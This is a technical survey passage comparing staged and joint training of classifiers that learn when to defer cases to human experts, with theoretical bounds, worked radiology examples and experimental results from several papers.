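This fairly describes the two full procedures that Narasimhan and colleagues recommend, since both use the expert's answers in the first stage. But it is wrong about the rejector loss itself, which requires only information about where the classifier errs. Narasimhan and colleagues state that this loss gives a calibrated deferral rule for any base classifier, and they had already applied it to ordinary classifiers in their supplementary experiments.

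The 2023 loss does go further when there are several experts, because it compares them all at once with a single softmax. Narasimhan and colleagues suggested a sequence of separate deferral functions, each determining whether to stop at the current expert or pass the case on. That suits a cascade of increasingly large models, where the order is obvious. It is less natural for a trainee, a specialist in lung disease and a specialist in bone injuries, who have no such order.

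With one expert, the two losses could have been compared directly in 2023, using the same frozen ResNet-4, ResNet-10 expert and training images, and differing only in whether the weights were rewards or costs. On SVHN, the classifier alone was right on 91% of images, so ties between two correct answers must have been common, and cost weighting would be expected to help most there.

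## What is lost by fixing the classifier first

Fixing the classifier before learning the rejector loses nothing if the classifier is as accurate as its inputs allow. The classifier's answer matters only on the cases that the system keeps, and on each of those the best answer is the most probable label, regardless of the other cases. A classifier that always picks the most probable label is therefore optimal with any expert and any rejector, and using the expert's answers during training could not have improved it.

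Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove the same in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* for systems that predict a number, with a fixed cost c per deferral. The best prediction is the average value of y among cases with features x. If the model class contains the function that gives this average for each x, that function is optimal under every rejector.

They also illustrate what happens when the class of classifiers is too simple, using 35 points and an expert who is always right. The most accurate straight-line classifier labels 24 points correctly, but the system must defer 20 points to get 34 right. Another line labels only 21 correctly, yet the system then needs only 15 deferrals to get 34 right. The conflict between accuracy and fewer deferrals disappears once the classifier can draw a curved boundary, because it no longer has to give up one region to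 do well in another.

### Two groups of X-rays and room for only one

Suppose 51% of X-rays belong to group A and 49% to group B, and the model class contains only two classifiers. One is right on every X-ray in A and wrong on every one in B, and the other does the reverse. The radiologist is right only on A, and there is no penalty for deferring to the radiologist.

| Classifier | Error on its own | Best rejector | Error of the system |
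|---|---|---|---|
| right only on A | 49% | makes no difference | 49% |
| right only on B | 51% | defer A, keep B | 0% |

Staged training picks the classifier that is right on group A, because its error rate is two percentage points lower. The radiologist misreads the same X-rays as this classifier, so no rejector can reduce the error. Joint training picks the less accurate classifier and a rejector that sends group A to the radiologist, and the combined system makes no mistakes.

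Staged training loses accuracy here because the classifier's strengths overlap with the radiologist's. If the radiologist were right only on B, staged training would also reach zero error. Joint training needs much more of the radiologist's time, since it defers 51% of cases. With a fee of c0 per deferral, its deferral loss is 0.51 · c0, which is still below 0.49 for any c0 under 0.96. If the radiologist can read at most a share b of the X-rays, the classifier that is right on B leaves an error of 0.51 − b, so it is the better choice once b exceeds 2%. But at b = 10% most of the advantage is gone, because the system still errs on 41% of cases.

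Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, give a general test for whether a classifier trained alone could be improved. When ordinary training has converged, small changes to the parameters no longer lower the average loss, because gains on some cases cancel losses on others. If the total gradient over the cases that the best rejector would defer is not zero, the total over the cases it would keep must be equal and opposite. Some small change to the parameters would then lower the loss on the kept cases, and so the system's loss, because the expert handles the rest.

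Few real networks will satisfy this balance exactly, so nearly every frozen classifier can be improved in this sense. But the test applies to the smooth training loss and doesn't measure how large the improvement is. The step might move a predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.82 and leave every label unchanged.

### How large the gap can be

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) relates the size of the gap to the complexity of the model classes, measured by their VC dimension. A class H of binary classifiers "shatters" a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension d(H) is the size of the largest set that H shatters. It is 1 for the two classifiers in the example, 3 for straight lines in a plane, and p + 1 for linear classifiers with p features.

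Their Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data, perfect training, two labels and no fee. For a given class of classifiers H and class of rejectors R, consider the largest gap between staged and joint training that any distribution of cases and any expert can produce. Let Δ be the smallest value of this worst-case gap among all pairs of classes with the same two VC dimensions. Then

1 / (d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R) / d(H).

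The lower bound generalises the X-ray example. It uses d(H) + 1 almost equally common points, labelled so that no classifier in H gets them all right, but for any d(H) of them, some classifier in H gets those right. One point is slightly rarer than the rest and another slightly more common. The expert is wrong only on the rarest point. Staged training chooses a classifier that is also wrong only on that point, so the system has an error of about 1/(d(H) + 1). Joint training chooses a classifier that is wrong only on the most common point, defers that point to the expert and makes no mistakes. The bound is 1/2 for d(H) = 1, and the 49% gap in the X-ray example would move towards this bound if the two groups were closer in size. The bound is 1/4 for straight lines in a plane and about 0.001 for linear classifiers with 1,000 features.

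For the upper bound, Charusaie and colleagues construct classes in which a classifier can give the label 1 to at most d(H) points and a rejector can defer at most d(R) points. The classifier doesn't have to label deferred points, so deferral makes at most d(R) of its labels available for other points. Joint training gains at most the value of the d(R) least useful of the d(H) labels, which cover at most a fraction d(R)/d(H) of the cases.

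Neither bound applies to every pair of classes, although Charusaie and colleagues describe both that way. The lower bound requires a class that can fit any d(H) of the d(H) + 1 points. Linear classifiers can do this. But a class that can label a few fixed points freely and gives every other point the same label has no gap, because its label at one point never limits its label at another. The upper bound holds only for the best pair of classes. If the two classifiers in the X-ray example could also label 100 rare images in any way, the VC dimension would rise from 1 to 101, but the gap on groups A and B would still be close to 49%. To work out its loss, a clinic therefore has to know whether raising accuracy on the deferred cases lowers accuracy on the kept ones, which it cannot tell from the complexity of its network.

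Charusaie and colleagues also varied the size of the classifier in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Their simulated expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The staged system used the confidence-comparison rule, and the joint system used a version of Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss. As the classifier grew and the rejector class stayed fixed, the accuracy advantage of joint training shrank, in line with the theorem. But the two systems also had different kinds of rejector, so some of the accuracy gap could come from poor estimates of confidence or of the expert's reliability, which are faults of the rule and not of freezing the classifier.

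### Why the two-stage guarantees are compatible with the gap

Narasimhan et al. and Mao et al. bound a staged system's excess deferral loss in terms of how well each stage trains. In the X-ray example, both stages train perfectly. The first finds the most accurate classifier in H and the second finds the best rejector for it, but the system is still 49 percentage points worse than the joint optimum.

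Narasimhan and colleagues' bound includes the first stage's approximation error, which is the difference between the classifier's error and the lowest possible error. Here that difference is 0.49 − 0, so the bound equals the actual loss.

In Mao and colleagues' theorem, the shortfall appears in the minimizability gap of the first stage. The best single classifier in H has an error of 0.49, while choosing a classifier separately for each case would give an error of 0, so the gap for classification error is 0.49. The gap is larger for cross-entropy, at about 2.25 if each classifier puts a probability of 0.99 on the label it picks. The first-stage term is then √(2 × 2.25), or about 2.1, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

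The simpler form of that theorem assumes that the gaps are zero. If the gap for classification error is zero, one classifier in H is at least as good as all the others on every case, so joint training cannot gain by accepting errors on some cases to avoid errors on others. This condition is weaker than requiring the most accurate possible classifier. The class that can assign any labels to a few points satisfies it, even though it may be far from accurate.

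Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for regression: the excess loss is at most a prediction error plus a calibration error. The prediction error is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the best one. Like the term in Narasimhan and colleagues' bound, it includes deferred cases. If the model is off by 3 on half of the cases, that error adds 4.5 to the bound. With c = 1, deferring all of those cases would add only 0.5 to the loss.

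### Training the same networks both ways

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compares fixed and joint training directly. In the main design, one network predicts the label, another predicts the human's answer, and a third predicts the label once the human has answered. The system asks the human when the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the penalty for asking. Unlike the deferral systems described so far, it can also overrule the human's answer. Fixed training fits each network to its own task, while joint training links the three through a smooth approximation of the whole decision and fits them all to the team's loss.

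The experiments used two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct one. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for the spread of breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. The human answers came from a panel working under time pressure, and the correct answers from a pathologist with unlimited time. The total loss combines errors with a penalty for asking the human. The table shows the percentage by which joint training reduced this loss for penalties from 0 to 0.2.

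| Task | Network | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | one layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 50 hidden units | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 100 hidden units | −1.1% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | one layer | −3.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 20 hidden units | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.0% | 0.03% | 2.3% |

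On both tasks, joint training's average advantage fell as the network grew, and at some penalties for asking, the fixed version was slightly better. The exception was a simpler design with only a classifier and a rule for asking, where joint training on Galaxy Zoo cut the loss by 10–15% with one layer and by 29% with two.

The CAMELYON16 figures are uncertain because the dataset has only 127 slides with panel answers, and not all the differences were statistically significant. Joint training also had several attempts in the comparison, because Wilder and colleagues trained joint models with different weights on errors and queries, then reported the one with the lowest loss for each query penalty.

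Unequal costs made joint training more useful. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, the average reduction for the largest CAMELYON16 network rose from 0.03% to 1.7%.

The errors on CAMELYON16 follow the same pattern as in the X-ray example. About 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. The fixed model had an error rate of 29% in that group, while the joint model made no errors there but made more on slides that the pathologists read almost perfectly. This large shift in where the model erred reduced the team's total loss by only 2%.

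### Alternating between the classifier and the rejector

Okati and colleagues start with a classifier trained alone and then improve it in rounds. In each round they rank the training cases by the classifier's loss minus the expert's, set aside those with the largest difference, up to a limit b on the deferral rate, and retrain the classifier on the rest. The ranking requires true labels and expert answers, which new cases lack, so after the last round they train a separate network to reproduce the final split.

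If the loss is smooth and the training steps are small enough, each round lowers the training loss. The first round gives the staged solution, so with the ideal split, later rounds can only improve on it for the training cases. For convex losses, Okati and colleagues bound how far the result can be from the joint optimum. This bound doesn't shrink to zero with more rounds, and it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − b)² as the deferral limit b rises. Deep networks have no such bound, and the procedure may stop at a local minimum.

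One demonstration of the effect uses 72 artificial points. The value of y follows a shallow S-shaped curve in two intervals and a steep one in two others, but the model is a single S-shaped curve with one adjustable slope, so it cannot fit all four intervals.

| How the model was trained | Rejector | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| alone | none | 0.0053 |
| alone | best for this model | 0.0020 |
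| with deferral | best for this model | 0.0009 |
| with deferral | best for the model trained alone | 0.0031 |

The expert's errors average about 0.0038 but vary by interval, so the frozen model with a rejector beats both the model alone and the expert. This staged system achieves three quarters of the improvement available from joint training, but joint training still cuts the error by more than half, from 0.0020 to 0.0009. With the wrong rejector, however, the jointly trained model does worse than the staged system.

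Okati and colleagues then used about 25,000 tweets that several people had checked for hate speech, and 10,000 Galaxy Zoo images. On each dataset, their best system had a lower test error than the best from any of four alternatives, including a version of Raghu and colleagues' triage and Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss. The best systems could defer up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxy images to people.

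### A joint optimum that training may miss

A joint optimum is never worse than a staged one, because the staged pair is also available to joint training. This assumes that training finds the optimum, which Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 can be very hard even for linear models. Even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error even slightly below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different.

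The proof uses an expert who always answers "no disease". The system then reports disease only when the rejector keeps the case and the classifier predicts disease, so the two linear boundaries must together separate the diseased cases from the rest. Finding two such boundaries is known to be hard, although a single linear classifier that makes no mistakes is easy to find when one exists. Staged training doesn't solve this problem either, but it substitutes two ordinary classification problems for which good tools exist.

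Surrogate losses make joint training practical, but a surrogate can lose the advantage that motivated joint training. With no fee, the softmax loss of Mozannar and Sontag is −log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_D(x), where p_D(x) is the probability on "defer". Let π_y(x) be the probability of the true label when only the labels compete, so that p_y(x) = (1 − p_D(x)) · π_y(x). The loss is then the sum of two parts:

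- −log π_y(x), which trains the classifier;
- −log(1 − p_D(x)) − 1{m = y} · log p_D(x), which trains the rejector.

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy over all cases, and the expert's answers appear only in the second. If the rejector can set p_D(x) freely, minimising the sum gives the same classifier as training it alone. In the X-ray example, with two equally confident classifiers, minimising this joint loss selects the one that is right on A and errs on 49% of cases, as staged training does. In a real network the two parts usually share layers, so the expert's answers can still influence the classifier, but only indirectly.

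Mozannar and Sontag also proposed giving the label term a smaller weight, α, when the expert is right. In the example, group A's weight in training the classifier becomes 0.51 · α, and the loss favours the better partner once α is below 0.96. However, the loss is no longer consistent. Charusaie and colleagues used this version in their CIFAR-10 experiment and tuned α, which explains how their joint system could shift the classifier's training away from examples the expert gets right.

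The loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023 addresses the problem directly. In the same notation it is

−2 · log(p_y(x) + 1{m = y} · p_D(x)).

When the expert is right, this loss is zero if the true label and deferring together receive all the probability. The system can therefore defer group A without any penalty for labelling it badly. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the loss is realizable H-consistent for classes closed under scaling. It is not convex, though, so gradient-based training may not reach the minimum.

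On synthetic data designed to have a perfect linear pair of classifier and deferral rule, the new loss reached an accuracy of 97.9%. The staged confidence-comparison baseline reached 91.8%, the same as the older one-versus-all joint loss and higher than the older softmax joint loss, which reached 89.1%. Another older joint loss, based on a mixture of experts, did best with 99.2%, but it came last on CIFAR-10 images with 55.0%.

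For linear models, an exact solver can minimise the training error directly if the dataset is not too large. On 1,000 noisy synthetic cases, the solver had a test error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate loss, 21.4% for the best older method and a best possible error of 7.5%. The solver was 3.7 points above the best possible error, while the two surrogate methods were at least 6.6 points above the solver, so much of their excess error came from the way they train.

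Joint training can also stop too early because the classifier doesn't train on cases that the rejector defers. Suppose a classifier is wrong on half of the X-rays of some type early in training, but would be wrong on only 5% with more training. The radiologist is wrong on 10%, and c0 = 0.05. The rejector compares 0.50 with 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and defers, so the classifier never improves on these X-rays. The system's loss on them stays at 0.15, though more training could have reduced it to 0.05. Li and colleagues prove that both joint and alternating training can get stuck this way in regression, because the rejector's decision depends on the total error and not on how much of it more training would remove. Okati and colleagues reduce the risk by first training the classifier on every case.

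Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the problem matters in practice. With a fixed deferral cost, they trained a network on all the data and then added a rejector based on similar past cases. This method did better on eight datasets than the joint and alternating methods they tried, and it was the only one that always beat deferring everything. With a budget of about 30% deferrals, the best staged method had a lower error on kept cases for two of four datasets, and the best joint method did for the other two.

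### Results with real human labels

Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with human answers available for every training case. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system. CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H contain photographs labelled by people, and the ImageNet-16H photographs have increasing amounts of noise. COMPAS is about predicting reoffending, and the last two rows cover findings on chest X-rays.

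| Dataset | Staged confidence comparison | 2023 joint loss | Joint softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.7% | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.8% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.8% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 79.2% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 74.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% |
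| Pneumothorax | 97.8% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Airspace opacity | 90.5% | 91.3% | 90.8% |

The staged baseline is within 1.2 percentage points of the 2023 joint loss on every row and 0.3 points behind on average. It beats the joint softmax loss on six of the nine rows and ties on one. Each ImageNet-16H test set has only about 240 images, so 1.2 points there is about three images. Selective prediction, which also keeps the classifier fixed, beats the 2023 joint loss on five rows.

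These results fit the theory, because most of the image models started from large pretrained networks, which leave less conflict between cases. Using pretrained networks also limited how much joint training could change, since on ImageNet-16H only the last layer was trained. COMPAS is an exception, because the staged baseline came out slightly ahead even though the models were linear. Staging hurts a simple classifier only if the expert could take over the cases that compete for the classifier's capacity.

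The alternating method of Okati and colleagues did worse than the staged baseline on eight of the nine rows and tied on the other. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the method was at a disadvantage because it uses the probability of each human answer, and they had only one answer per example. It would be at the same disadvantage in a clinic with one radiologist's reading per image.

The staged baseline's large shortfall came on CIFAR-10, with a small network and a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. The baseline reached 62.1%, against 79.5% for the 2023 joint loss. Selective prediction reached 74.7% with a classifier trained in the same ordinary way as the baseline's. If the two frozen classifiers were about equally good, a better rejector would have recovered at least 12.6 of the 17.4 points, so fixing the classifier first accounts for at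 most 4.8 points.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the confidence comparison first, and recommend their own loss especially when the model has to be small. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that if the confidence comparison does badly, it is worth training a better rejector on the same frozen classifier before deciding to retrain the classifier.

### Joint losses with several experts

Adding experts gives joint losses more ways to damage the classifier. Besides the joint softmax, Montreuil and colleagues in 2026 examined several losses meant to repair it and found a different fault in each:

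- A winner-take-all loss rewards only one correct expert per case. It lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert with a small early lead can shut out the rest.
- A 2025 loss by Mao and colleagues rewards the total probability on all the correct options. It doesn't distinguish between correct experts, and its training signal fades when that total is close to zero.
- An asymmetric softmax has the right minimum, but on individual cases the errors in the experts' scores also change the label scores. This interference can grow with the number of experts.

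The table gives the accuracy of each system in their CIFAR-10 test with redundant experts.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that never defers | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Hybrid loss with separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Winner-take-all loss | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| 2025 loss of Mao and colleagues | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

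With the last three losses, the system was less accurate than an ordinary classifier with no experts. With the asymmetric softmax, the classifier's own accuracy fell from 83.1% with 8 experts to 68.0% with 32. With the 2025 loss of Mao and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance for ten classes. A staged system starts with the classifier in the first row and leaves it unchanged.

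Only the hybrid loss improves on that classifier, by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. It does so by keeping the expert's answers out of the label scores, which also gives up the main theoretical benefit of joint training. In the X-ray example, training with it would produce the classifier that is right on A, as staged training does. The improvement is therefore evidence for protecting the classifier from the deferral objective rather than for adapting it to the experts.

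Freezing only part of the classifier may not protect it. In a test with real annotators, Montreuil and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained the final label and deferral scores together. With the asymmetric softmax, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 47.0% as the number of annotators rose from 5 to 20. Getting the safety of two-stage training therefore requires freezing the label scores as well as the pretrained network.

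## How many expert labels each approach needs

Most of the comparisons so far gave both approaches the expert's answer on every training case, which few clinics have. A hospital's archive may hold 50,000 chest X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis, while the radiologist who will take the deferred cases has read only 1,000 of them. Staged training can use the whole archive for the classifier and needs the radiologist's answers only for the rejector. Plain joint training needs x, y and m together for each case, so it can use only the 1,000 X-rays the radiologist has read.

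This imbalance is common. True labels often come from a lab test or a majority of several annotators, as Charusaie and colleagues point out, whereas deferral depends on one particular person's answers. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) note that each new expert must also supply a new set of answers, which becomes costly where staff change often.

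### A bound for each approach

Proposition 1 of Charusaie and colleagues compares the two approaches for two labels and no fee. Let n be the number of cases with both a true label and an expert answer, N the number with only a true label, and ρ the expert's error rate over all cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system's error exceeds that of the best pair in H and R by at most

- staged: Rad_N(H) + 2 · Rad_n(R) + 2 · min{ρ, Rad_{nρ/2}(R)} + C · √(log(1/δ) / min(n, N)) + ρ · exp(−nρ²/2);
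- joint: Rad_n(H) + 2 · Rad_n(R) + 2 · Rad_{nρ/2}(R) + C · √(log(1/δ) / n) + ρ · exp(−nρ/2).

Rad_n(H), the Rademacher complexity of the class H on n cases, measures how closely the best model in H can match labels of +1 or −1 assigned to those cases at random. The labels contain no pattern, so a close match means the class is flexible enough to fit noise. If the models also output +1 or −1, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a class with a single model has a complexity of 0. Noise is harder to fit on more cases, so the complexity falls as n grows, roughly as √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d.

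The first term in each bound is the error from learning the classifier, which depends on N in staged training and on n in joint training. The second is the error from learning the rejector, which depends on n in both. The third arises because the rejector must learn where the expert errs, and only about nρ of the n answers are mistakes. The fourth term, in which C is a constant, accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, and the last accounts for the chance that the sample contains unusually few expert mistakes.

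The minimum in the third term makes staged training look better than it should, because the proof step that produces it works equally well for joint training. A fair comparison should include the minimum in both bounds, as the table does for the hospital, with N = 50,000, n = 1,000 and a radiologist who errs on 10% of X-rays. The table uses √(d/n) for the complexities, with d = 100 for the classifier and 10 for the rejector, and omits the last two terms.

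| Price of learning | Staged | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| the rejector | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| the expert's mistakes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Fifty times as many cases make the classifier's term about seven times smaller. The other two rows stay the same, so extra diagnoses cannot bring the staged total below 0.40. The advantage also depends on the classifier being the more complex model. If both models have d = 10, the totals are 0.41 and 0.50.

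These totals are far too large to predict an actual error rate. Charusaie and colleagues use a version of √(d/n) with an extra logarithm, which raises the 0.32 to 0.81. A larger upper bound for joint training means that the proof guarantees less, but joint training may still do as well or better.

The proposition also assumes that H contains the best possible classifier, so fixing the classifier first loses nothing even with unlimited data. This assumption fails in the X-ray example, where the classifier can fit only one of the two groups. There the staged bound would need an extra term of 0.49, which remains however much data there is. The proposition therefore covers cases where staged training has a statistical advantage and no capacity gap offsets it.

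Staged training also does not change how fast the number of expert answers needed grows as the target error shrinks. Both approaches need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² expert answers to guarantee an excess error of at most ε, so halving ε takes about four times as many. Both bounds hold only if the radiologist's 1,000 X-rays are a random sample of the archive, which they would not be if colleagues had sent only the difficult ones.

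### Experiments with scarce expert answers

Charusaie and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, again with a simulated expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the rest. They varied the share of training images that had an expert answer and ran each setting ten times with three methods:

- Staged training fitted the classifier to all the images and a second network to the expert's errors on the expert-labelled ones, then compared confidences.
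- Joint training used only the expert-labelled images.
- A semi-supervised joint method first trained its network to classify the images without expert answers, then applied the joint loss to the others.

Staged training was the most accurate when most images lacked an expert answer. Adding preliminary training helped the joint method, but it still trailed staged training when expert answers were scarce. These two methods had access to the same data, so missing labels can't explain the whole gap. One possible cause is that the joint method's second phase updates the network on a small set of images and undoes some of what the network learned in the first, which can't happen when the classifier is frozen.

 

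An earlier experiment by Mozannar and Sontag, with simulated crowdworkers, had the opposite result. It used 50,000 images with only a true label and 5,000 that also had an expert answer. The staged confidence comparison reached 95.1%. A joint model reached 96.0% when it first learned to classify the 50,000 images, and 96.3% when a separate model first predicted whether the crowdworker would be right on each of them. The joint systems deferred 39% and 48% of images, against 21% for the staged one. If each deferral carried a fee c0, the better joint system would lose its lead once c0 passed about 0.04, although none of the systems was trained with a fee. The two experiments used different networks, experts and numbers of expert answers, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

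Having few expert labels is also different from having little data overall. Mozannar and Sontag trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images that all had both a true label and an expert label, so staged training had no extra true labels to use. The joint loss reached 70.1% and the staged baseline 62.3%. They attribute the gap to the baseline having to train two networks, while the joint method trains one.

### Learning first where the expert errs

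If the hospital can choose which X-rays the radiologist reads, it can learn more from each answer. With CAL, a standard active-learning method, the hospital keeps every model that agrees with the answers so far and sends the radiologist only the X-rays on which those models disagree.

Charusaie and colleagues first applied this to rejectors, asking the expert wherever two surviving rejectors disagreed. These queries can continue forever, because if the classifier and the radiologist are both right on some type of X-ray, a rejector that keeps it and one that defers it both make no error on it, and no answer from the radiologist can eliminate either.

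Their second algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, therefore leaves the rejector until its second step. It first uses CAL to learn a function f(x) that predicts whether the expert's answer will differ from the true label. It then applies f to a large set of cases with true labels and looks for a classifier and rejector that together make no mistakes on them. This second step is joint training, and f lets it use cases that the expert never saw. A staged system could stop after the first step and use f as its estimate of the expert's error.

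Suppose the radiologist errs exactly when one feature of the image, spread evenly between 0 and 1, exceeds an unknown cutoff. Each reading rules out the cutoffs on one side of that X-ray's value. CAL picks X-rays at random from the range still in doubt and narrows that range to a width of 0.001 after about 14 readings on average. Picking X-rays at random from the full range would take about 2,000 readings.

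In general, the number of expert answers is on the order of

d(D) · Θ · log((Θ/δ) · log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε),

where D is the class that contains f. The disagreement coefficient Θ measures how large the region of disagreement remains as the surviving models close in on the right one, and it is 2 for the cutoff example. The algorithm still needs on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² true labels, but those are the cheap ones.

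Charusaie and colleagues compare their log(1/ε) with the 1/ε² of Proposition 1, but note that the new result needs stronger assumptions. Some pair in H and R must make no mistakes, and some f in D must predict the expert's errors perfectly. Under assumptions like these, even labeling randomly chosen examples would take only about 1/ε expert labels, up to a logarithm. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the fair comparison is therefore between 5 labels and 100, rather than 10,000.

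The second assumption is hard to defend when the expert is a person. A tired radiologist may misread an X-ray that she would normally get right, and one such mistake makes CAL permanently discard the correct f. The published test avoided this problem because its simulated human was always wrong when a single feature was above 0.3 and always right when it was below. In that test, the algorithm needed fewer human answers than staged or joint training to reach a similar error. Another limitation is that the algorithm selects its questions without using the classifier, so it may request readings of X-rays that the classifier never gets wrong.

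### Asking one expert per case

With several experts, the cost of training multiplies. The two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues needs every expert's answer on every training case. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this to at most one answer per case. They treat the frozen classifier as one of K options and start with a large set of candidate routers. For each labelled case, their algorithm

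1. picks one of the K options at random, each with probability 1/K;
2. finds the largest difference between any two surviving routers in the loss term for that option, and uses it as the probability p of asking;
3. if it asks, stores the answer with a weight of K/p;
4. discards routers whose weighted average loss is clearly above the lowest.

The weights correct for the answers the algorithm did not obtain. With three options and p = 0.2, it obtains a given answer one time in 15, so each answer it does obtain counts 15 times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss from a full set of answers.

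After T cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen router's expected surrogate loss is within 2Δ of the best candidate's, where

Δ = (K + 1) · √((8/T) · log(2T(T + 1)|R|²/δ))

and |R| is the number of candidates. With three options, 2,048 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 cases, 2Δ is still 0.46 on a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee shows that the method converges but says little about any realistic training set.

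A second theorem limits the expected number of questions to a multiple of

E* · T + (K + 1) · √(T · log(|R|T/δ)),

where E* is the best router's surrogate loss. It assumes that at least one option is right on every case. If E* is 0, the number of questions grows only with the square root of T, apart from a logarithm, and a refined version of the theorem makes the growth logarithmic. But ties keep E* above 0. When two options are both right, the logistic loss on that case can't fall below 2 log 2 before scaling, however good the router. For a model and a radiologist who both read most X-rays correctly, the theorem therefore allows a number of questions proportional to T.

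DeSalvo and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten public datasets. They simulated one expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed on the others, so choosing an expert was nearly the same task as predicting the class. The budgeted router was about as accurate as one trained on every expert answer, but used only 35–40% of the answers on the two-class datasets and under 30% on those with more classes.

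Most of that saving comes from asking one expert instead of all of them, which alone cuts the number of answers to 50% with two experts, 10% with ten and 4% with 26. On the two-class datasets, deciding whether to ask at all removed only another 10 to 15 percentage points. The only baseline was the method that asks every expert. A comparison with a router trained on one randomly chosen answer per case would show whether the more elaborate part is worth its computation.

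A clinic with a single radiologist should also change the first step, because the algorithm would otherwise pick the frozen classifier half the time, and the clinic already knows whether the classifier is correct on every labelled case. DeSalvo and colleagues also give a version for joint training with similar guarantees, but their experiments cover only the two-stage version.

A system that learns while in use faces the same asymmetry. In the setting of *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the true outcome can arrive for every case, which reveals the model's own error, but an expert's answer arrives only if the system requests it. For their LLM with human reviewers, Saketos and colleagues prove that any algorithm that does well across all problems of this type must collect on the order of log T expert labels at each confidence level where the best policy keeps the case. Those labels are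 needed to rule out the possibility that deferring would be better there.

### Predicting the missing answers

Hemmer and colleagues have the expert label a random selection of cases and generate artificial expert answers for the rest. They first train a network on all the true labels and use it to turn each image into a list of features. A small model then learns from the few real answers to predict whether the expert will be right. It also learns from the images the expert did not label, since it is trained to give the same prediction for an image and a heavily distorted copy. For each of those images, the artificial answer is the true label if the model predicts that the expert is right, and a random wrong label otherwise.

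Any deferral method can be trained on the completed data. Hemmer and colleagues tried the joint softmax loss, the staged confidence comparison and the alternating method of Okati and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, with the classes merged into 20 groups, they simulated one expert who was right on 60 of the 100 original classes and another who was right on 90. With 120 real answers instead of 40,000, the joint loss kept about 99% of its full-set accuracy. On chest X-rays with a real radiologist's readings, 12 answers were enough to keep 99.1% of full-set accuracy with the joint loss and 98.8% with each of the other two methods.

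These percentages are relative to the accuracy with a fully trained rejector, which makes the method look better than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 88% of cases alone and on 90% with a fully trained rejector. Keeping 99% of that 90% gives an accuracy of 89.1%, which preserves only about half of the gain from deferral. In these tests, the combined systems still beat both the classifier alone and the expert alone.

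Twelve readings are also too few to learn much about one radiologist. If she errs on 10% of X-rays, there is a 28% chance that the 12 contain no mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues graded their predictor with the F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall. One version scored 92.6 after 12 readings and 92.0 after 500. If a correct reading counts as the positive class, assuming that a radiologist with 90.5% accuracy is always right would score 92.3. The system may therefore have worked much like Chow's rule, deferring whenever the classifier was unsure. The evidence of learning is stronger for the weaker simulated expert, where 40 answers gave a score of 79.7 and assuming the expert is always right would give about 65.

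Artificial answers could also widen accuracy gaps between groups of patients. Compared with training on the full set of readings, the gap between men and women shrank under two of the three methods and grew slightly under the third. The gaps between age groups grew under all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. Hemmer and colleagues did not find that the gaps widened systematically, but they recommend monitoring them.

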